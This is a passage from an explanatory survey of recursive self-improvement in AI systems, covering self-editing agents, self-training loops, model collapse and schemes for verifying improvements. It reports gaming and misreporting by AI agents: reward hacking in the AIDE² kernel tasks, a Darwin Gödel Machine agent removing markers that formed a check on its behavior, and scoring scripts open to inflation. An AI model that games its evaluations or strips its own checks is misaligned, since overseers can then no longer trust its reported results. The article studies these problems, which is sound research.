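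The other domain was designing reward functions, which set the goal for a simulated robot as it learns to move. The agents practiced on rewards for walking forward. The held-out task was to make a four-legged robot raise its torso as high as possible, and the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. With most of the resulting rewards, the robot learned to jump, while with those from a competing method it often learned only to stand tall.

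That competing method was a Darwin Gödel Machine whose suggestion step the researchers had rewritten by hand for the new domains. It scored 0.59 in paper review and 0.348 in reward design, and neither score was statistically significantly different from the hyperagents'. Without the rewriting, it scored zero in both. On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, which is comparable to the original Darwin Gödel Machine. The main practical gain so far is not having to redesign the improver for each new kind of task. Zhang and colleagues tested separately whether the evolved meta agents are better improvers.

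*RSIFlow*, a design from October 2026, also has a meta agent that revises its own harness. The meta agent can also edit the weights of the agent that solves the tasks, but its own model stays fixed.

### AIDE²

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies the same approach to agents that do AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measure of how well it works, such as the accuracy of a model the code trains. The agent tries one change after another until it has spent a fixed sum of money, then submits its best version. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

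A research agent's score is its average result over three families of tasks: training models, designing algorithms for hard puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other agents. The inner loop receives one set of scores while it works, and the outer loop grades the submitted versions on data unavailable to the inner loop. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if this grade beats the best so far. Every candidate has the same budget for each task.

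In an eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. These grades were the loop's development signal. For an audit, Srikanth and colleagues used four benchmarks from outside the run:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
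| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The last column is the harder comparison, because Weco's engineers had developed their own agent over two years, whereas the starting agent was a deliberately stripped-down version of an older system. The final agent is clearly better on the programming contests, but on the second and third benchmarks its lead is about the size of the statistical error or smaller. The weather result is striking because the loop had never worked on anything similar, but it comes from one task and three attempts.

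The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and favors those that have worked. It also replaces the full history with a short summary, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more money for further attempts. Srikanth and colleagues replayed one accepted change, a rule meant to stop the agent from submitting a solution that had scored well by luck, and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

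The study also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving the real aim. The agents had to speed up routines for AI chips. A result counted as hacking if the routine ran faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of its speed advantage in a real training program. The hacking rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, although nothing in the loop rewarded agents for hacking less.

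In the main run, Weco's agent proposed every change, using a stronger model than the agents it edited. The improved research agents became the next versions to edit but did no editing themselves. The run therefore shows improvement in the edited agents, while the agent editing them stayed the same. A later test put one of the improved agents in charge of the outer loop, but the result was inconclusive.

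### AlphaEvolve and the code that trains models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves other programs but does not rewrite its own code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its loop, which imitates natural selection. A language model takes some of the better programs in a population and writes altered versions, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores them. The best working programs go back into the population. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system can keep several separate populations to preserve variety.

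AlphaEvolve is relevant to recursive self-improvement because some of the programs it produces can speed up the training of AI models. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses in data-center scheduling, circuit design, compiler-generated code and kernels for matrix multiplication. Kernels are the low-level routines that run on AI chips, and matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training a language model, so a faster kernel makes training cheaper. The developers may then train a better model for the same money, and that model may later write better proposals for AlphaEvolve.

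This feedback is slow because it has to pass through the training of a new model, which usually takes months. By contrast, the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in two weeks, and each working one could start editing code immediately. The gain also shrinks before it reaches the new model. If a kernel accounts for 5% of training time and a new version runs 25% faster, training takes only 1% less time. The developers then have to use that saving to make a better model, and the model has to be better at proposing code in particular.

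People also do much of the work, including choosing the problem and writing the starting program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would steer it toward valid solutions. Srikanth and colleagues point out that such systems make their products more efficient but don't change the research process that produces them. Still, this indirect route can eventually lead to a new model, which none of the self-editing agents can give themselves.

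### What the edits cannot reach

The self-editing systems all propose changes to code, test the results and build on what they keep. They differ in whether an accepted edit affects the part that proposes the next one:

| System | Who proposes edits | Does an accepted edit change the proposer? | Versions available for further editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The current improver | Yes | The latest |
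| Meta Agent Search | A fixed meta agent | No | All tested designs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A fixed model suggests, the parent agent implements | In part | All that can still edit code |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | An agent chosen by its clade's record | In part | The whole family tree |
| Hyperagents | The meta agent inside the parent program | Yes | The whole archive |
| AIDE², main run | Weco's own agent | No | The best so far |

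In every case, the weights of the model that writes the edits stay fixed. This matters because much of an agent's ability comes from its model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent solved 20% of its SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Wang and colleagues ran essentially the same agent with GPT-5 mini, it solved 40% of a similar set before making any edits. The newer model added about 20 points, compared with 30 points from two weeks of self-editing.

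Headline scores are hard to compare when systems use different models. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* cites a 2026 system that solved 78.3% of a set of 60 tasks, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of the same tasks. The 2026 system used a newer model, Qwen3.6, so the scores alone don't show which system searches better.

Better models may also make some edits unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that recent models need less elaborate harnesses on current coding benchmarks, but they expect outside tools, memory and parallel work to remain useful on harder tasks because a model can't absorb them into its weights.

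People also choose the tasks and usually control the scoring. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluation fixed for safety and to make the experiments more stable. They list this as a limit on how far the system can improve.

Keeping the scoring out of an agent's reach can be difficult. The markers that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent removed were part of a check on its behavior, but the code that wrote them was in the agent's own files. In AIDE², one task had a faulty scoring script that gave up on all of its test cases if one failed. The final agent's code includes a patch that fixed this fault, but the same kind of access could presumably have let an edit inflate the score.

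## How do models improve by training on their own output and judgments?

The self-editing agents all kept their model's weights fixed. Other loops train a model on its own text, so each round produces new weights, and the new model writes the text for the next round. Every such loop needs a way to choose which outputs to train on, such as an answer key, a set of tests or the model's own judgments.

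### STaR

STaR, which Eric Zelikman and others introduced in 2022, uses an answer key. Suppose a model attempts 100 arithmetic problems, writing out its reasoning, and gets 40 right. STaR keeps the reasoning behind those 40 answers. For the other 60 problems, it shows the model the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it, which might produce another 25 usable solutions. The model trains on all 65, and the retrained model starts the next round.

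Without STaR's hints, the model would train only on problems it could already solve. The filter checks the answer but not the reasoning, so a faulty argument that reaches the right answer stays in the training data. The method also needs problems with known answers, which rules out most requests for advice or an essay.

### Models that grade themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, replaced the answer key with the model's own grades. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. One round then works as follows:

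1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of five. It does this three times, and the loop averages the grades.
4. The loop pairs the best answer with the worst, and drops the pair if their grades are equal.
5. The model trains on the pairs by direct preference optimization, a method that makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

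Yuan and colleagues trained a model on answers it had graded itself, then measured how often GPT-4 chose its answers over those of GPT-4 Turbo. The share was 9.94% before any self-graded training, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. The second gain was almost as large as the first, but two rounds are too few to show a trend. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and they concluded that the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has.

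People and other models still had some influence on this loop. A model wrote the grading examples, but Yuan and colleagues kept only those whose rankings matched people's. They also used Claude 2's comparisons to decide when to stop each round of training.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simplified form of self-grading that uses no outside help. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, so training makes likely answers more likely. In an idealized form of this update, at one particular strength, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. An answer that starts at 50%, with rivals at 30% and 20%, rises to 66% after one round and 87% after two. The model therefore gives its initially most likely answer more consistently, whether or not that answer is right.

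Yuan and colleagues' loop trains the model on its own answers but gives it no further direct training in grading. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore trains the model in grading as well. In each round, the model answers prompts, grades the answers, and judges which of its gradings are better, then trains on the preferred answers and gradings. The method also has to control answer length, because model judges tend to favor long answers and training on their grades makes the answers longer and longer.

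When training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method beat Self-Rewarding training, and the model's grades came to agree more closely with people's. The closer agreement is the more important result because people's grades come from outside the training loop. Nothing inside the loop checks the model's judgments of its own grades, so a bias shared by all three roles can persist. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which a model's judge accepted more and more of its answers while hidden accuracy stayed the same.

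### A teacher that has seen the solution

A grade doesn't show where a solution went wrong. Distillation gives more detailed feedback by training a "student" model to match a "teacher" model's predictions for each token. It is on-policy if the training text comes from the student's own attempts. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, but the teacher is also given the correct solution.

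An earlier method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), kept the teacher frozen at its initial weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in this approach. When an attempt ended in a wrong answer, the frozen teacher gave a 94.5% probability to stopping there, even though it had the correct solution. It gave only 22.0% to words such as "Wait" at points where the student had gone back to check its work.

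Yin and colleagues instead update the teacher every round, using the latest model as both student and teacher. The student attempts a batch of mathematics problems. The teacher, which also sees the solutions, goes through each attempt and gives its probabilities for every next token, and training moves the student toward those probabilities. The student also tries to shorten each attempt without seeing the solution, and trains on the result if it is shorter, complete and correct, which adds a length limit to STaR's filter.

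With Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 65.97% on four competition-level benchmarks, 35.62 percentage points above OPSD. Yin and colleagues ran both student and teacher with Qwen3's "thinking" mode switched off, so part of this gain may come from restoring some of the checking and backtracking that the model already does in that mode.

In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, in OPSD itself, showing the teacher the solution barely changed its predictions. Most of the benefit came from the student imitating a teacher run in thinking mode.

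They also re-examined Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), whose teacher sees a successful attempt and any error messages. The original coding study had tested the model on the problems it trained on, holding back only some of the test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues held back half of the problems instead, and compared SDPO with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO also trains on the model's own attempts, but it simply makes those that score above the group's average more likely. After 200 training steps, accuracy on the unseen problems had changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

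| Model | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on the training problems by 18.4 points, even on test cases the model had not seen. The model had learned to solve those particular problems without getting better at programming. Training on chemistry questions raised the chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7% but lowered the average in four other domains by 16.6 points. Adhinarta and colleagues did not test Yin and colleagues' method, but SDPO also updates its teacher during training, using a running average of the student's weights. Updating the teacher therefore does not by itself prevent this kind of overfitting.

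### Loops that write new training data

A loop can also look for a model's weaknesses and write new questions to correct them. In *ECG-RSI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. In each round, the model answers 3,000 feedback questions and an agent looks for patterns in its mistakes. The agent writes three recipes for new questions. One adds practice on weak topics, another contrasts conditions the model confuses, and the third changes the mix of difficulty and question types.

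Some questions use real recordings. For others, the system edits a recording, for instance by lengthening one interval, then measures it again to check that the edit worked and did not change other features. Each recipe yields 10,000 questions. A separate copy of the model trains on each recipe's questions together with all the earlier data, and the copy that does best on a selection set enters the next round.

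The model's most obvious weakness did not always indicate the best training recipe. The initial model confused two types of heart block 52% of the time, but in the first round, extra practice on weak topics scored higher than contrasts (42.66 versus 40.51). Contrasts scored higher in the next two rounds.

Wang and colleagues also tested each round's model on seven outside benchmarks:

| Round | Errors on the feedback questions | Average outside score | Gain |
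|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,189 | 30.15 | |
| 1 | 983 | 43.22 | 13.07 |
| 2 | 803 | 46.23 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 640 | 46.61 | 0.38 |

The errors kept falling at a fairly steady rate, but the gains on outside benchmarks almost disappeared. The last gain is too small to count as progress, since the first-round score has a standard deviation of 1.40. Scores fell on four of the seven benchmarks in round three. The model may still have been learning something, because its scores on two other test sets rose that round, by 1.38 and 3.96 points.

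The system also repairs its question generator when edits fail. With the editing tools frozen, the generator took 36,723 attempts to produce 10,000 acceptable questions, compared with 16,193 for the full system. After one round, the model trained on the frozen version's questions scored 39.29, compared with 43.22 for the full system. Improving the generator seems to have helped, at least in the first round.

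*DataFoundry* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) improves only the program that generates training data. In each round, a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol turns a written specification into a program, which produces a small pilot set of training examples from documents in a field such as finance. The agent checks the examples for qualities such as factual support and correct arithmetic, traces any faults to a part of the program, and revises the specification. The program produces the full dataset only after the last round, and that dataset is used to train a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B. The trained model never helps to write the next dataset, so its gains can't feed back into the loop.

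After two rounds, DataFoundry's Finance score was 66.1, compared with 64.8 for the strongest competing generator and 57.8 for general instruction data without finance examples. Overall performance was best after two rounds and worsened with more. Yang and colleagues report that the pilot assessments also tend to worsen after two rounds, so the loop's own measurements gave some sign of the decline.

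Gains can also continue for several rounds. *The Trinity* (2026) describes a system of multimodal agents that refines its modules while keeping its backbone model fixed. The first round brought the largest gain, but the next three together added 6.4 points on unseen tasks.

### Model collapse

Training on model-written text can also make models worse. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy or variety over generations of models that learn from their predecessors' output. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, begin with the ideal case of unlimited data. If the old model produces text with distribution Q and the new model has distribution R, the new model's expected loss is

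H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q), the entropy of the old model's output distribution Q, doesn't depend on the new model R. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q, and is zero only when they are identical. The imitation loss is therefore lowest when the new model is an exact copy of the old one, so imitation alone doesn't push the new model to improve.

A model trained on a limited sample of another model's output copies it imperfectly. If each generation learns only from 100 samples of the previous one's output, an output with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample, and later generations then can't recover it. Zenil and colleagues measure variety as the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation adopts the frequencies in N samples from the previous one, this chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N per generation. With 100 samples, about 13% of the original variety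 remains after 200 generations.

Outside data can prevent this. Suppose a share αₜ of generation t's training distribution comes from a fixed outside source and the rest from the current model. Each generation then multiplies the model's distance from the outside source by 1 − αₜ. The distance shrinks to zero if the shares add up to infinity, which can happen even if each share is smaller than the last, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial distance remains. When samples are limited, the distance still shrinks to zero if the shares add up to infinity and the sample size N grows fast enough that N times αₜ increases without limit, because the correction then outweighs the sampling noise.

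Real training is more complicated than the simple mixture these formulas describe. Zenil and colleagues note that other researchers prevented collapse by keeping the old data when they added new data, or by correcting the synthetic data. ECG-RSI retrains on all its earlier questions, and STaR discards solutions with wrong answers, so neither is the pure imitation that the formulas describe.

### Does a closed loop have to stall?

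Zenil and colleagues argue more generally that a loop can't reliably improve if the same model supplies the proposals, the training targets and the judgments. They tested this on 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. A program saw the first eight digits of a sequence and looked for rules that fit. Over 14 cycles it added one digit at a time to its evidence, in one of three ways:

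| Source of the added digit | Accuracy on later digits | Exact rule found |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 0.538 | 2.1% |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 0.990 | 87.5% |
| The true sequence, where candidate rules disagreed most | 1.000 | 100% |

The closed loop's accuracy stayed close to its initial level, even though its rule always fit the evidence it had accepted. Internal consistency therefore did not indicate whether the loop was improving.

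The design largely guaranteed this result, because a digit predicted by the current rule can't contradict that rule, so the closed loop couldn't discover a mistake. The other two loops also received 14 more true digits, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of checking a guess from that of having more data. The program searched a list of rules that included the right one, and no language model trained on its own output.

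The general argument is sound when a model only imitates its own outputs, but most training loops in use select among those outputs. STaR and GRPO select them using answer keys or tests, and Zenil and colleagues agree that such loops can improve a model even when it writes nearly all of the training data. Their example is a chess program that learns by playing against itself, where the rules still determine the winner.

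Self-Rewarding is the harder case because the model makes the selection. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo still doubled, as judged by GPT-4. This is possible because a model may recognize a good answer more reliably than it produces one, and training can turn that ability into better answers. Processing data can't add information about the outside world, a result known as the data-processing inequality, but a model can still learn to make better use of information it already has, as Zenil and colleagues acknowledge. A model that grades itself can therefore improve for a while, but it can't discover new facts about the world this way, and it has no protection against its own systematic errors.

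According to the paper's subtitle, self-improvement is not near "without symbolic model synthesis". Any system that builds explicit programs, proofs or hypotheses and tests them independently meets this condition, so it is weaker than it sounds. Coding agents that run tests already do some of this.

### Changing the grader without losing the standard

A fixed grader may become too easy to satisfy, while one that changes freely may drift. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let agents and graders evolve together but check every new grader against a fixed reference. Their system uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search method to edit code without changing the model's weights.

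The search runs in stages called epochs. Within each epoch, one fixed grader scores all the agents' work. Meanwhile, the search edits other graders and tests them on examples that people have labeled, such as Olympiad proofs with human marks. At the end of the epoch, a new grader replaces the current one only if it does better on those examples, by a cautious estimate that accounts for how few tests it has had. The system then deletes all scores that depended on the old grader and regrades old work when the search needs it.

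The fixed reference limits how far the graders can drift, but it may also limit how good they can become. Iacob and colleagues therefore add another test in some domains. In paper reviewing, a grader evolved by an earlier method accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. When the Red Queen system replaces a reviewer, it collects AI-written papers that the old reviewer accepted and rewards new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions, though a more lenient reviewer agreed with more of them.

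The system also helped in coding, where an evolving code reviewer supplemented ordinary tests. The best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator.

The results for mathematical proofs are weaker. A panel of three graders scored proofs out of seven, and the best evolved prover averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a human-engineered prover for Olympiad problems. One of the graders came from the same search as the evolved prover. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-engineered one 4.08. With standard errors of about 0.4 on the full panel's averages, neither comparison shows a real difference. The evolved prover still beat the one from a fixed-grader search, which scored 3.60 without the evolved grader, but the search that found the evolved prover used about four times as many tokens. The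 evolved grader matched human marks more closely than the fixed graders did, but this has not yet produced a prover clearly better than the human-engineered one.

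## How are the ways of verifying an improvement classified?

STaR uses an answer key to decide which changes to keep, the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a benchmark, and Self-Rewarding training uses the model's own grades. Some classifications from 2026 sort systems by what changes, others by who or what checks the change, and others by how much the evidence has established. A system can rank high on one of these scales and low on another.

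*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* summarizes three levels of self-improvement that Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. At the lowest level, a program changes its own code without necessarily getting better, as some computer viruses do. At the next, it improves within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. At the highest, it improves its ability to improve. These levels describe outcomes, so placing a system in one of them requires the evidence that is in dispute. The newer classifications focus more on that evidence.

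### What improves, and who checks it

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu, sorts systems along two axes. The first is what the system improves:

- **Deployment-time self-evolution** covers changes a system makes while in use. It may revise an answer, adapt its weights to one query, or edit its harness, memory or skills.
- **Training-time self-iteration** covers models that train on their own output or judgments, such as STaR and Self-Rewarding.
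- **Self-evaluation** covers improvements to the judges, tests and other signals that define "better" for the rest.
- **Auto research** covers systems that do research themselves, including AlphaEvolve.

The second axis is how much people are involved. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal selects the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its changes without human review. Most published systems have a human on the loop.

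This classification is useful for seeing where human checks remain. Chen, Wang and Qu are most concerned about closed loops that also rewrite their own evaluators, because nothing outside such a loop defines what counts as better. They call this open-ended self-improvement, as opposed to bounded refinement, which uses a fixed external evaluator.

They also state that their map leaves out whether a system's objective is still worth pursuing and how a single system develops over time. Both axes take the objective as given. A system that improves its answers, then its grader and then its research method would occupy three separate places on the map, with nothing to show that they belong to the same system.

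### The verification hierarchy

The same survey ranks the signals that loops use, from the most reliable to the least.

The first category is **formal verifiers**, which include type systems and proof checkers such as the one for Lean, a language for formal proofs. They typically fail by accepting a valid proof of the wrong statement. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which rates the ground truth behind a verifier on its own scale from L0 to L5, gives the example of Safe, a system that checks each step of a model's reasoning in Lean. The checking is rated L4, but the translation of the steps into formal statements, which a language model does, is rated only L0.

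**Execution feedback** comes second. The system runs a program and observes what happens, using tests, compilers or benchmarks. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses its edits this way. Tests are incomplete, so a program can pass them all and still fail on an input that nobody tried. A loop that works against one benchmark for long enough will also find ways to game it. The problem gets worse when a model writes both the code and the tests, because one misunderstanding of the task can produce a wrong program and tests that accept it.

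The third rung is **learned judges**, which include model judges and reward models (networks trained to predict people's preferences). They can grade an essay or a conversation, for which no test suite exists. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a study in which model judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but were also affected by answer order and favored their own answers. A judge is also limited by its own competence. If a model is trained hard enough to raise a learned score, the true quality of its answers peaks and then falls.

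The last category, **intrinsic signals**, consists of a model's confidence in an answer, the probability it assigns to that answer, or the agreement among several of its attempts. These signals are available for any task and require almost no additional resources. They typically fail by rewarding confident mistakes, which training then reinforces.

In an experiment that Chen, Wang and Qu describe, models from three providers criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but rose again after a single verification step in the third round. This fits the hierarchy, but the measure shows only that the models were repeating themselves. It doesn't show that their answers were poor, because a model that had reached a good answer would also have less to change.

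The more reliable signals in this ranking cover fewer tasks. For example, a model's stated confidence can be used as a signal for any task, including essays, which a proof checker can't grade.

Chen, Wang and Qu find that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the hierarchy, which they present as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Part of the pattern may arise because improvement is easier to demonstrate in mathematics and coding, which have good tests. An equal improvement in giving advice would be harder to demonstrate.

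The same survey also contains exceptions in both directions. In one study of reinforcement learning for coding, the signal was a dependable pass or fail, yet the model's success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. In another, a model got better at coding by training on samples of its own output with no verifier. A reliable signal therefore seems neither sufficient for improvement nor always necessary, though a loop without one has less protection against its errors.

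The hierarchy also gives little information about which part of the work a signal examines. A learned judge that grades every step might catch faulty arguments that STaR's answer key misses, even though the judge ranks lower. Step-by-step grading takes more resources, and early work on it needed a great deal of human labeling.

### Levels that call for different audits

A signal's reliability doesn't determine how much evidence a particular change needs. *Diving into Reliable Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Hou and colleagues, addresses this by dividing self-evolution into five levels. Chen and colleagues, in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe the scale as running from changes to outputs at L0 to changes to the evaluation criteria at L4, with matching external audits and controls at each level. Their own four kinds of change, from task-local corrections to criterion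 changes, partly follow this scale.

The levels are mainly useful for choosing an audit. If a system has only rewritten one answer, it's enough to check that answer. If it has replaced its grader, the new grader's approval doesn't prove that the system improved, so the audit needs a standard that the system did not change. Tencent's *New Research on Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), which announced the survey, gives the core principle that no update should control the only evidence for accepting it.

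In a survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu and colleagues classify updates by which of six kinds of object changes. They also compare updates by the feedback behind them, what later versions inherit, and the controls that remain outside the system. These comparisons apply to self-training, memory and skills, agent design, editable improvers and automated research.

This classification helps attribute a gain to its cause. According to Chen and colleagues, it comes with a test protocol that separates gains on a task, gains that last or transfer, and gains in the improver. The protocol requires sealed test tasks, repeated runs, a control with no updates, and another with a frozen improver. To test the improver itself, it requires a "swap test", in this terminology.

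*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), on robots and other embodied systems, uses similar labels for something else. Its levels rank the evidence for a claim, whatever the system changed:

| Level | Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Adaptation within a task | Feedback changes the current attempt, and a reset then discards the change |
| L1 | Lasting gain | What the system retains helps in later, independent attempts |
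| L2 | Inherited revision of the process | The system revises part of its improvement procedure, and the revision governs later updates |
| L3 | Better improver | The revised improver produces larger gains from the same starting learners, with matched resources and independent tests |

The step from L2 to L3 matters most for recursion, because a system that rewrites its improver and keeps using the result reaches L2 even if the new improver is no better. Duan and colleagues make the same distinction in another 2026 survey. They call recursion structural when an inherited revision controls later rounds, and effective when the revision also produces better successors.

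### One system on several scales

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how far these classifications can diverge. Chen, Wang and Qu's scheme classifies it as deployment-time self-evolution because it edits a harness. The label is slightly awkward, since the agent did all its editing in a research run before anyone deployed it. It has a human on the loop, because a benchmark scored the agents and the researchers inspected the edits afterward. Its signal is execution feedback, which is on the second rung. An agent that only adds useful notes to its memory, using a test suite to select them, would get the same classification.

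Wang, Hou and colleagues' levels separate those two agents more clearly. The Darwin Gödel Machine ranks above L0 because its edits persist and below L4 because its benchmark never changes. Its exact level depends on whether an edit counts as a change to the agent or to the improver, since a better file editor changes both the agent and part of the improver.

Sorting by the object changed, as Wu and colleagues do, raises a similar difficulty. That object is a file of harness code, which suggests agent design, but the system is also an editable improver. The classification affects what evidence is needed: an agent design needs evidence of a gain on protected tasks, which the system's result on the full Polyglot benchmark largely provides, while an editable improver also needs a swap test.

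The original experiments reach L2 on the evidence scale from *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, because later agents inherited the edits and used them to make further edits. They don't reach L3, which requires both improvers to start from the same agent. The control in which the starting agent made every edit doesn't meet that requirement because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it compares whole runs.

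The two classifications disagree more sharply about the Red Queen Gödel Machine. It replaces its graders, which puts it at or near the top of Wang, Hou and colleagues' L0–L4 scale. But it accepts a new grader only after testing it against fixed human labels, so it still performs bounded refinement by Chen, Wang and Qu's definition. Their definition seems more informative about the risk of drift, while the L0–L4 scale makes it clearer that an audit can't rely on the system's current grader.

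### Faster search or wider reach

A score can rise because a system more often finds solutions it could always have submitted, or because it becomes able to submit solutions that its old rules excluded. None of these scales distinguishes between the two. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives formal definitions that do.

Let x be a task, z a proposed solution, and R(x, z) the statement that z really solves x. The system submits z with a record t, such as a list of edits or a certificate, and A(x, z, t) means that the final checker accepts the submission. The interface around the checker determines which records the system may use. It can grant support, written σ, such as extra information or permission to edit more files. E(x, σ, t) means that the interface allows record t for task x with support σ. The default support is σ₀.

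A system S then has two sets of tasks:

Native reach: L(S) = {x : E(x, σ₀, t) and A(x, z, t) for some t and z}

Closure frontier: F(S) = {x : E(x, σ, t) and A(x, z, t) for some σ, t and z}

Native reach is the set of tasks that have an acceptable submission under the default settings. The closure frontier is the set of tasks that have one under at least one combination of settings the interface allows. The default settings are one such combination, so every task in native reach is also in the closure frontier. Membership in either set depends only on whether an acceptable submission exists, so a task can belong even if the system would take a million years to solve it.

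Lu also requires the checker to be sound, meaning it accepts only submissions that solve the task. One of the paper's examples is a function that should return an item from a three-item list, or a default value if the requested position doesn't exist. A faulty repair checks only the upper limit, so position −1 wrongly returns the last item. A checker that tries positions 0, 2, 3 and 4 accepts this repair and is therefore unsound. One that tries all eight positions in the task's range, −3 to 4, rejects it.

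A third checker requires a certificate, which is a complete table of results. If the interface never lets the agent submit one, the task is in neither the frontier nor native reach. If the interface supports certificates as an option, the task is in the frontier but not in native reach. If it supplies them by default, the task is in both.

An update can improve a system in three ways. Better search finds acceptable solutions more often or with fewer resources, without changing native reach or the frontier. Internalization makes optional support part of the default, so native reach grows within the old frontier. Frontier expansion adds tasks for which the old system could not produce an acceptable submission under any settings.

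The containment theorem states when an update can't have expanded the frontier. Let S be the old system and T its successor, and suppose that two conditions hold for every task x and record t:

1. If T's checker accepts some solution to x with record t, then S's checker does too.
2. If T allows record t by default, then S allows it with some form of support.

Then L(T) ⊆ F(S), so everything in the successor's native reach was already inside the old frontier.

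The proof starts with any task in T's native reach. T allows some record for the task by default, and T's checker accepts a solution with that record. By the second condition, S allows the same record with some support, and by the first, S's checker accepts a solution with it. The task therefore belongs to F(S).

Lu calls the result elementary, but it is useful because it specifies what someone claiming a new capability has to show. If a task lies outside the old frontier, then for every record that wins T's acceptance by default, either S never allowed the record or S's checker would not have accepted any solution with it. A higher benchmark score does not establish either condition, and the claimant also has to rule out every submission the old system could have made, including those it never tried.

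Moving a check from one part of the system to another doesn't count as an expansion either. For example, developers might move a rule that blocks edits to a certain file from the harness into the final checker. Lu proves that both sets stay the same as long as the combined rules do.

### Repairing Boolean programs

Lu demonstrates the distinction with very small programs whose solutions a computer can count. Each program takes d true-or-false inputs, written as ones and zeros, where d is a power of two and at least four. Pairs of inputs feed into gates, pairs of gates feed into further gates, and a single gate at the root gives the output. A program with eight inputs has seven gates. Every gate starts as AND, and a repair may change it to OR or to XOR, which outputs one when exactly one of its two inputs is one.

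A task is a complete table of desired outputs, with 256 rows for eight inputs. The checker compares a repaired program with every row. Under the old permissions, the agent may edit only the four gates next to the inputs, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible programs. If it may edit all seven gates, there are 3⁷ = 2,187. Each program computes a different function, so the two frontiers contain 81 and 2,187 tasks.

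By default, the agent may edit only one gate, so its native reach is three tasks. If the developers let it edit all four lower gates by default, its native reach rises from 3 to 81 tasks but the frontier doesn't move, a change called internalization.

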